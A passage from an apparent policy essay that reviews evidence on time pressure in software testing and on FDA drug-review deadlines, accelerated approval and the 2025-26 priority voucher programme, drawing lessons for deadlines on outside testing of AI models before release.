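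Hurried testers can do well if there are enough of them. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, had 130 students test software by hand, some in a fixed two-hour slot and others for as long as they needed. Five hurried testers, working ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester who worked 9.9 hours. This comparison mixes the effect of hurry with the effect of using five testers instead of one. Individually, the hurried testers found fewer defects. Groups also produce duplicate and invalid reports that someone has to sort out, and the benefit of adding testers eventually levels off. Mäntylä and other colleagues, reporting a later experiment, criticised the unequal conditions of the two groups.

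That later experiment, reported in *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), had a stronger design. Its 54 student volunteers reviewed software requirements for defects and wrote test cases based on them. The experiment had two sessions, one about a cash machine and one about an online shop, and the group that worked under time pressure in the first worked without it in the second. Some students attended only one session, so there were 97 sets of results instead of 108.

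The pressure came from the marking. A student who finished in 5 minutes had the score multiplied by 1.8, one who took 45 minutes kept the score unchanged, and one who took 85 minutes had it multiplied by 0.2. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Under pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Test-case score | 23.6 | 23.5 |
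| Test-case score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

Students under time pressure worked much more efficiently, and their test cases were no worse. They found about 9% fewer defects, a difference that could easily be chance but could also reflect a moderate real loss. Students who spent longer tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that pressure reduced the number found only because students spent less time testing.

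That distinction matters for political deadlines because a student in the experiment could accept a lower multiplier and spend another ten minutes looking for a defect, whereas a tester whose access to a model has ended cannot continue. The stakes were also small, since the whole exercise counted for 3.6% of the course points. Mäntylä and colleagues did not measure how serious each defect was, so a hurried student who found four trivial defects scored the same as an unhurried one who found four serious ones. They recommend moderate pressure for limited periods on well-structured tasks, and they did not test deadlines that keep a team under strain for months.

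Experience may affect how well testers cope with time pressure. Students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the others found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. This pattern was not statistically significant, but it resembles findings from golf and accounting that experts coped better with time pressure than novices did.

The kind of task probably matters more. Kuutila and colleagues review an experiment in which participants who had less time to write database queries did not work faster and produced fewer correct queries. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that people can speed up a search for as many defects as possible, but not a task that requires one correct answer. AI testing includes both kinds of work. Checking a batch of answers against a list of rules resembles the defect search, while working out why a model failed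 a difficult task, and whether better tools would have let it succeed, is more like writing database queries.

Of the review's studies that measured results statistically, seven found that time pressure improved efficiency, two that it helped only up to a point, and two that it reduced efficiency. Nine found that quality declined under time pressure and three that it improved, though the difference was negligible in two of those three. Kuutila and colleagues suspect, like the 2014 experimenters, that quality falls mainly because people spend less time on the work. If so, a deadline that trims wasted hours may do little harm, but efficiency gains as large as those in the student experiment could not make up for cutting a test from thirty days to five.

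The same review includes evidence on risk and record-keeping. Most studies of risky choices found that people took more risks under time pressure, although Mäntylä and colleagues cite a gambling experiment that found the reverse. Written work seems to be among the first things to suffer. In one survey, lack of time or money was the most common reason software designers gave for not recording the reasons for their choices. In another survey, 75% of 226 people named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software.

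One experiment in the review found that people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, contrary to Austin's model, in which people conceal delays. In another experiment, where participants chose software to buy, those short of time concentrated on general points and spent less effort on details. But participants who were short of time and also had to write down their reasons searched for information best. The task was buying software, not testing it, so the result is only a hint that requiring written reasons can make hurried people more careful.

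## Statistical studies of drug reviews under a legal clock

The students in those experiments lost little if they rushed and made a mistake. Reviewers at the FDA have worked to deadlines since the early 1990s, and their mistakes can hurt many patients. Researchers can also follow each drug for years after approval to see whether the FDA had to add a warning or the drug left the market, which is a clearer record than most official decisions leave.

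### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to Harvard News Office (2008). Reviews grew longer as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide on applications within set times. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the original limits as 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Priority applications are for drugs that promise a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy. In 1997 Congress cut the standard limit to ten months and kept the priority limit at six.

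The FDA had to meet the limit for nine in ten applications or risk losing the fees. By 2008 these fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A single late decision would not have lost the FDA this money, but a late application could no longer count towards the target, so the FDA had much less reason to hurry once the date had passed.

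The Act therefore gave the FDA both more reviewers and less time. If drugs approved after 1992 had turned out safer or more dangerous than earlier ones, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Better methods for detecting side effects would have further complicated the comparison. The main studies avoid this problem by using only drugs approved under the deadlines, and comparing those approved just before their deadlines with those approved earlier or later.

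### When the deadline moved, the approvals moved

Carpenter and colleagues followed the reviews of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, month by month. For drugs still under review, the table gives the chance of approval in a given month as a multiple of the chance at the same point in a review before the Act. The figures account for the year of submission, FDA staff numbers and the company.

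| Deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Standard, 12 months (1993 to 1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard, 10 months (since 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

Before the Act, approvals of standard drugs did not bunch around the tenth or twelfth month. Under the first deadline they bunched in the twelfth, and when Congress changed the limit to ten months in 1997, the ratio for the tenth month rose from 0.4 to 7.8 while the ratio for the twelfth fell from 11.7 to 3.8. It is hard to see what besides the deadline could have caused this shift. The drop after the ten-month deadline is less certain than the rise before it, because the difference from the eleventh and twelfth months was not statistically significant.

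The smaller peak three months after each deadline probably comes from the three-month extensions that the FDA sometimes grants. Carpenter and colleagues classed each approval by its original deadline, so a drug that the FDA hurried through at the end of an extension would have gone into the comparison group. If haste does cause harm, this would make the measured difference in safety smaller than the real one.

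### Warnings and withdrawals after last-minute approvals

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs approved just before the deadline turned out worse, as Carpenter's earlier mathematical work on deadlines had predicted. They found that approvals were 3.4 times as likely in the last two months before the deadline. Of the 97 drugs approved in those two months, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black-box" warning, the most severe kind that the FDA puts on a label. The same was true of 7 of the 216 drugs (3%) approved at other times.

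For withdrawals alone, the odds ratio was 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. (An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by its odds in the other, so 1 means no difference.) The data were therefore compatible with anything from a slight to a very large increase in the risk of withdrawal. *News Briefs*, in a trade newsletter, named four of the withdrawn drugs that the FDA had approved at the deadline: the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol.

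Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found no relation between the length of a drug's review and later problems. This counts against the simple complaint that fast reviews are dangerous. It also counts against the possibility that drugs approved just before the deadline were doubtful cases that would have caused problems whatever the date. If that were the explanation, the hardest cases should be among the drugs that missed the deadline, and problems should become more common as reviews get longer. The problems seemed to come from the rush before the deadline. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because some of the drugs approved late won approval only after the company had supplied more evidence, which could make them safer than their long reviews suggest.

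### The dispute over dates

The FDA objected at once. KFF Health News reported in March 2008, in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*, that the agency's database gave different approval times. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA could not replicate the Harvard numbers, and its deputy director Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

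Throckmorton's remark does not fit the 2008 data, in which 31% of approvals came in the last two months. Throckmorton and the researchers may have been counting different deadlines. When the FDA turns a drug down and the company applies again, the new review has its own deadline, and an approval that meets it could come long after the original one. If most approvals came just before one deadline or another, many of the "other" drugs in the study had also been rushed at the last minute, and the comparison was less reliable than it looked.

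Carpenter published corrected figures in July 2008. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed "a whole bunch." In the new count, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That made last-minute approvals about three times as likely to lead to a severe problem, down from about four and a half times in the first count. KFF Health News reported that Carpenter stood by the conclusion.

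These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, small disagreements about dates could change the result. If three of the 13 had fallen outside the two-month window, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual test. If the last-minute drugs had had severe problems at the same 5% rate as the rest, there would have been about nine fewer problem drugs in thirteen years, though nine such drugs can still injure a great many people, as Vioxx did.

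Downing and colleagues later studied a different set of drugs, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Healio (2017) reports that 23.6% of them were near-deadline approvals and that the researchers counted 123 safety events, made up of 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among the near-deadline drugs. This supports the Harvard finding, though the ratio is lower and almost all the events were warnings. A warning means that the FDA learned something after approval, but not necessarily that a slower reviewer would have learned it before.

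### The end of the review

The larger study by Carpenter and colleagues, which appeared in print in 2012, covered 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. It took account of the disease, the year of submission, whether the drug had priority status, how many drugs for the same disease already existed and how many the company had got approved before. The results for drugs approved within two months of the deadline were as follows, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

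| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The FDA and the companies also issued about 70% more safety alerts for these drugs, in a smaller sample of 247. The result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance. The other results are statistically significant, but the interval for safety withdrawals is about as wide as it was in 2008, so the size of the effect was still uncertain four years later. Carpenter and colleagues paired last-minute approvals with similar drugs approved at other times, to reduce the influence of differences between the groups. They report that the results varied somewhat with the method, but that no version of the analysis produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

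Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines make drugs less safe by rushing the last stage of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the label. A longer review would not usually enrol more patients, because a company finishes its main trials before it applies. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and that the agency rushed to finish labels. Cohen and colleagues describe how rushing could hurt patients even when the decision to approve is right. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses at particular doses, and a hurried reviewer may allow an unsafe dose or fail to warn about a dangerous combination with another drug.

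Limited evidence supports this account. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to put a drug before an advisory committee once it had deadlines. These meetings seem to matter for labels, since the committees discussed the label at all 26 meetings in a sample from 2008, and only two of those discussions were cursory. After deadlines were introduced, drugs approved just before their deadline also seemed less likely to have gone to a committee, but that difference was significant in only one of two analyses. Carpenter and colleagues say they did not test whether rushed consultation or labelling caused the later problems.

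Their account fits the schedule of an AI release better than the drug comparison as a whole does. Late in the schedule, a developer adjusts the safeguards, decides who may use the model and for what, and writes the system card. A deadline could harm this work even if it didn't affect the tests of the model's abilities.

### The FDA's replies

Three FDA staff members, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that it left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and that its data contained several clear errors. With cleaned data and more controls, they find the link between time pressure and later safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant".

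The same three, with two colleagues, then published an analysis of their own. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, asked whether anything that the FDA knows before approval can predict trouble afterwards. Their study differs from the 2012 one in several ways:

| | Carpenter and colleagues | Schick, Miller and colleagues |
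|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 337 new drugs | 219 new small-molecule drugs |
| Applications | 1993 to 2006 | From 21 November 1997, with the drug on sale before the end of 2009 |
| Source of data | The researchers' own collection | An internal FDA database |
| Factors not in the other study | Number of earlier drugs for the disease; company's earlier approvals | Size of the clinical trials; boxed warning at approval |
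| Approval near the deadline | Linked to warnings and withdrawals | No link to either |

By July 2016, 11 of the 219 drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning, and drugs that already had one at approval were 3.88 times as likely to receive another. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, explains that doctors accept more risk from priority drugs because they treat more serious diseases. Priority status could therefore create a false link between deadlines and safety problems if priority drugs were also more likely to be approved at the last minute. But the 2012 study accounted for priority status, so it cannot fully explain why the results differ.

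The sample's starting date may matter more. The FDA's sample excludes drugs submitted before late November 1997, so it lacks nearly all the reviews under the original 12-month limit. It also lacks Rezulin and Baycol, which the FDA approved earlier that year. If the FDA handled deadlines badly at first and then learned to handle them better, both studies could be right about the years they cover. Carpenter and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that agencies adapt in this way.

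A study with few cases can also miss a real link. Suppose that 60 of the 219 drugs won approval near the deadline and that haste tripled the risk of withdrawal. The 11 withdrawals would then split into about six among the 60 drugs and five among the other 159, and an ordinary statistical test would miss a difference of that size about half the time. The FDA's result is therefore weak evidence about withdrawals. It is stronger evidence about boxed warnings, because there were 30 of them. A test would very probably have detected a tripled risk of a boxed warning, though it could still have missed a doubled one.

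Schick, Miller and colleagues conclude that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems, since nothing easy to measure in the application reliably predicts them. This is a reasonable warning against expecting too much of longer reviews, but it goes further than the evidence supports. An interaction in a table of trial results is not "easy to quantify", but a careful reader might notice one that a hurried reader missed.

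### December and other informal deadlines

Officials also hurry to approve drugs before dates that no law has set. Cohen and colleagues looked at drug approvals from 1980 onwards in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other four combined, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States, approvals were also 45.5% more common in the last third of a month than in either of the other two thirds, and the extra day in long months explains only a small part of that difference.

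These surges coincide with local holidays. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in America, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in America or Europe. The surges do not match the legal limits, which differ from country to country, or the FDA's reporting year, which ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators are trying to finish work before a break, and cite similar spikes in patent approvals, court decisions and government spending.

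Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. This result is statistically strong in Europe but borderline in America. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the American evidence is stronger, with an increase of about 24%, compared with only 8% in Europe. The effect remained in the American data after adjusting for market size, which matters because popular drugs attract more reports. It also seemed worse in busy Decembers. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that month had about 10% more reports.

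Cohen and colleagues considered whether regulators save their hardest cases for December, and found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than those approved in other months. They also considered whether companies time their submissions of risky drugs so that decisions fall in the December rush. They calculated when a decision on each American drug was due under the legal clock, and found that drugs due in December had no more reported side effects than the rest.

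This clears the companies of gaming the calendar, but it poses a problem for the main argument. If deciding in December makes drugs more dangerous, drugs due in December should show at least some of the harm, because presumably more of them are decided that month. Perhaps the effect was too diluted to detect, or perhaps the drugs whose reviews regulators choose to finish in December differ from the others in some way the data do not record.

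The estimate of lives lost starts with the roughly 77 drugs that American and European regulators approve each December. A drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports of side effects, so 20% more for each December drug comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports for each year's December approvals. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as much as 9,000.

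Neither number is a reliable count of deaths caused by haste, because doctors, companies and patients can all report a suspected side effect, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the death. Many side effects also go unreported, so the true number could be higher or lower. Cohen and colleagues say the effect on welfare is unclear because they can't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. But they argue that even if regulators are too strict in general, it makes no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for review in December.

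The December results suggest that abolishing a political deadline set by law would not necessarily give reviewers a calm and even schedule, since they appear to set deadlines for themselves when nobody else does.

### Refusals, unfinished evidence and small numbers

All these studies compare approved drugs only with other approved drugs, so they cannot show whether deadlines also lead to hasty rejections. Carpenter and colleagues left out rejected drugs partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them. They add that a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation. If deadlines do lead to hasty rejections, some patients waited longer for good drugs, and counts of warnings and withdrawals would not include those delays.

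The timing result carries over to AI most easily, because it concerns how officials organise their work rather than the drugs they review. An institute with thirty days to examine a model will probably deliver many of its conclusions close to the thirtieth day, whether the model needed two weeks or ten. The safety result carries over less directly, because a drug reviewer under pressure still has completed trials to read, while an outside AI tester often has to run the experiments during the access window. A short window then reduces the evidence as well as the time to think about it, so the drug studies could understate the danger of short deadlines in AI testing, even if the FDA is right that its own deadlines did no harm.

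It would be hard to find enough cases to repeat the Harvard study with AI models. The corrected data included about 24 severe problems among 314 drugs over thirteen years, and two teams with good records still could not agree on what they showed. An AI version would need the date on which testers received each model, the date by which they had to finish, and a record of later failures that used the same definitions for every developer. It would also need enough serious failures to compare, and waiting for them to happen would be undesirable.

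## Drug approvals granted before the evidence is complete

Companies had usually finished the main trials of those drugs before the FDA began its review. Since 1992 the agency has also approved some drugs on evidence that suggests a benefit but does not prove it, on condition that the company runs a further study afterwards. This arrangement, called accelerated approval, resembles releasing an AI system before finishing its tests, and researchers have three decades of records on whether companies ran the required studies.

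### An early marker and a later study

Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, trace accelerated approval to the HIV epidemic, when people with a fatal disease had to wait for new treatments while companies completed long trials. The FDA normally asks for a clinical endpoint, which measures how patients feel, function or survive. For a serious disease with few treatments, it may instead accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to the patient. The company must then run a confirmatory study to test whether the benefit is real. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the study succeeds and can withdraw it for that use if the study fails, though the drug may stay on sale for other uses.

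A review deadline limits the time for reading the evidence, whereas accelerated approval changes what the evidence has to show. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) accordingly lists priority review, which has a six-month goal, separately from accelerated approval. But many drugs get both. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer approvals that moved from accelerated to regular status, 83 of which had also had priority review.

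A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth, is used to predict a drug's benefit and reveals little about its harms. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug seemed to slow tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm this effect or to show that patients lived longer. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, survival was disappointing partly because more patients died from the treatment itself.

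Whether early approval is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly failed drugs leave the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug has an even chance of working and the confirmatory study takes three years. If the drug works, each year of early access provides 10 units of benefit, and if it doesn't, each year on sale does 5 units of harm. Early approval then gains 15 units on average and loses 2.5 for each year that a failed drug stays on sale, so it is worthwhile if failed drugs leave within six years. If the drug has only a 30% chance of working, the gain is 9 units and the yearly loss is 3.5, so failed drugs would have to leave within about two and a half years. An agency that withdraws failed drugs quickly can therefore justify approving drugs that are less likely to work.

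### Late studies and slow withdrawals

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, looked at approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. The FDA had given companies a median of 3.5 years to finish each confirmatory study. Of the 100 studies completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late, including 15 of the 16 outside cancer. For 27 of the late studies, the company had since met the requirement or the FDA had released the company from it, a median of one year after the deadline. For another three, the company had withdrawn the approval. The other 24 were still unfinished, and half of them were at least 1.8 years overdue.

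The FDA took its review deadlines much more seriously than drug companies took their study deadlines, as the surge of approvals just before the review deadlines shows. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that companies faced few consequences for a late study and could keep selling the drug in the meantime.

Besides Tibau and colleagues, other researchers have followed approvals to see how they ended. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarises a study of cancer drugs, and Craven's *Study* (2025) describes a study of vaccines and drugs for other diseases.

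| Approvals | Number | Made regular | Withdrawn | Still awaiting an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1992 to 2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Cancer, 2013 to 2017 (AACR) | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Other diseases, 2013 to 2024 (Craven) | 50 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

The large share still waiting in the last row partly reflects approvals too recent to have an outcome.

Conversion to regular approval is a poor measure of success. Among the 46 cancer drugs in the AACR summary, the FDA converted 63%, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival, in a confirmatory trial. At least nine drugs therefore received regular approval without showing such a benefit. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, notes that the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it converts a drug, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug becomes harder.

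Failed drugs often stayed on sale for years. In Tibau and colleagues' data, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and a quarter of withdrawals took more than 7.9 years. Much of the delay can come before anyone knows that the drug has failed. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) mentions four cancer uses for which the first public report of a negative trial came between 12 and 113 months after approval. Craven reports in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (2025) that doctors used the drugs less after a negative result, even when the drugs remained on sale for other cancers, but doctors can't respond this way until the company finishes the trial.

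But early access also lengthened some patients' lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on 178,708 people in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. It counted only the period when patients could get a drug because of accelerated approval. About 45% of the patients took a drug for a use where it lengthened survival, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. The total gain was about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months per patient.

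The gains were very uneven, with three of the 90 approvals accounting for 68% of the total. The estimate also depends on a model that applies the survival seen in trials to Medicare patients, who may be older or frailer than trial volunteers. Even so, abolishing accelerated approval would have delayed those three drugs along with the failures, so finding the failures sooner is the better remedy.

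### Approvals over reviewers' objections

Officials can also use accelerated approval when the ordinary evidence falls short. The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that three of the advisers resigned. The drug's clinical effect had already been measured in trials and was too small, so it was hard to argue that the FDA was relying on an early marker only because better evidence would take time.

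In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, based on a very small increase in dystrophin, a protein that patients with the disease make almost none of. Key FDA staff thought that a level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but in the trials the level stayed below 1%. The company has since missed the deadline for confirmatory data and continues to sell the drug.

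After the Aduhelm dispute, the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies three that the FDA granted despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* lists them as Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Two of the three have left the market.

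The FDA's records of its meetings with Aduhelm's maker were incomplete. They listed 13 meetings, while congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA agreed to improve its meeting records but rejected a recommendation to define which applications must go to an internal council on accelerated approval. The inspector general closed that recommendation in May 2026 without any action by the FDA.

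The FDA could have met its review deadlines by rejecting these drugs, so the deadlines did not force it to approve them. But when an agency is allowed to accept weaker evidence on condition of a later study, pressure to approve can lead it to use that option for products that have already failed to meet the ordinary standard for approval.

### The 2022 reforms

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under later FDA guidance, a study is under way if the company has started enrolling patients, can show progress and has set a completion date consistent with diligent work. Companies must also now report on their studies every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval.

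Confirmatory trials are easier to complete if they start before accelerated approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial had started before accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it had not. Companies with more promising drugs may also start their trials sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of timing. Some of the difference is just the head start, but the rule should still aim for that because it shortens the time patients spend taking an unproven drug.

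In March 2024, the FDA used its new power to reject two applications from the drug company Regeneron for a blood cancer treatment because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. It was more flexible in September 2025, when it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, for a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and let the company wait until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory study. The company had planned to pay for the study by selling the faster-review voucher it would receive with the approval.

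It is harder to say whether the law has made withdrawals faster. Companies have contested only three, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the time each took from the FDA's proposal to the end:

| Drug | Procedure | Months to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | Before the reform | 11 |
| Makena (premature birth) | Before the reform | 30 |
| Pepaxto (blood cancer) | After the reform | 7 |

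A single case under the new procedure is encouraging but proves little. Withdrawals of cancer approvals have risen, from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then. But the increase began before Congress acted, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues acknowledge, and most companies gave up their approvals voluntarily when the FDA asked.

The AACR summary also reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years for cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that fall is inevitable, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on sale for nine years by the time the study came out in 2024.

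The reforms help less when a trial's results are unclear. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trial in 2024, but a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial looked favourable. The FDA refused regular approval and let the drug stay on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the company to withdraw the drug, and the company agreed.

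Stricter conditions may also lead companies and regulators to avoid accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, whose authors worry that the FDA now uses accelerated approval too little. A company that can get regular approval on similarly early evidence does not have to run a confirmatory study. A regulator that tightens the conditions on early release therefore has to monitor the regular route too.

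### A decision in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a programme that reverses the approach of accelerated approval by shortening the review while keeping the legal standard of evidence. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, the agency aims to decide on products that serve a national priority in one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists affordability and domestic manufacturing among the priorities, along with medical aims such as meeting large unmet needs.

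The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers on 16 October 2025 and announced the first approval on 9 December. The pilot was supposed to cover no more than five drugs, but it grew to 22. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of them and nine were still in the programme. That leaves one drug unaccounted for.

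McGovern reports that several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they would have without a voucher. The time from award to approval does not measure how long a review took, because a company may hold a voucher for months before it completes its application. Still, a voucher did not guarantee that a product would arrive within two months. Nearly seven months after the first awards, the FDA had approved seven products.

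Some of the reviews would have been quick in any case. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that staff chose several of the early drugs because they expected to review them quickly. Other reviews covered new uses of drugs already on sale. Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, says in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* that some of these would probably not have taken ten months anyway.

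Vouchers also saved time in ways that did not require less scrutiny. Companies with vouchers could submit parts of an application as they finished them, so reviewers could start reading before the rest arrived. Kate Rawson, an analyst quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *DIA*, says this removed "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the submission.

The FDA also saved time by cutting back the checks themselves. Perrone reports that the drug company Eli Lilly wanted FDA staff to spend one week, instead of the usual 60 days, checking for missing information on its obesity pill, and that the two sides settled on two weeks. According to one person involved, important data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing, and a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill, but that does not establish whether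 any missing data mattered.

In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed two voucher reviews, partly because of safety concerns that included a patient's death. The agency had said from the start that it could extend a review if an application was incomplete, complex or scientifically uncertain. Refusals are harder to count because the FDA seems to have stopped publishing its refusal letters for now, as Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

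### Who signs the approval

A director in the FDA's drug office normally approves a new drug after consulting the scientists who reviewed it. According to Perrone's sources, a committee of senior officials voted on the voucher drugs, and the reviewers had no vote. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals because he doubted the programme was legal. Sara Brenner, the agency's second most senior official, was next in line and also declined after looking into the law. The job of signing then went to the deputy chief medical officer, who worked under the head of the committee.

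The FDA's programme page gives a different account, saying that review teams make independent recommendations and that the product centre keeps the final decision. A spokesman for the health department told Perrone that reviewers could "adjust timelines as needed." The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since a recommendation can be independent and still have little influence on the decision. *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes a February FDA presentation stating that managers "may override pursuant to existing procedures".

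Former officials disagree about how serious this is. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, told a conference in June 2026 that expecting a two-month review was unreasonable and almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," as Eglovitch reports. Dan Troy, the agency's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives a commissioner wide freedom to reorganise reviews. But he expected the programme to be short-lived because Congress had never written it into law.

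Grail Sipes, another former official, objects in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* that the FDA records its reasons for awarding each voucher but does not publish them, even though the commissioner valued a voucher at more than $100 million. Drug companies want more openness too, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

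Troy's prediction may already have come true. Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, left in May 2026, and by June the FDA had disbanded the committee. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme and awarded no vouchers since he left. McGovern adds that career scientists again control the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. The health department says that the pilot is continuing and that the FDA is using comments from a public hearing to refine it.

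Nobody can yet judge whether the voucher drugs are less safe. In the corrected Harvard data on review deadlines, 5% of drugs with ordinary approvals and 15% of those with last-minute approvals later had a severe safety problem. At those rates, an average of 0.6 or 1.8 drugs out of twelve would have such a problem, and it could take years to appear. Even at the higher rate, there would be a one-in-seven chance that none of the twelve had one. Public Citizen cites an older finding that drugs approved through expedited routes had 48% more safety-related label changes than others. But those routes include accelerated approval, so the difference may not be due to short reviews alone.

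### Early release of AI on the same terms

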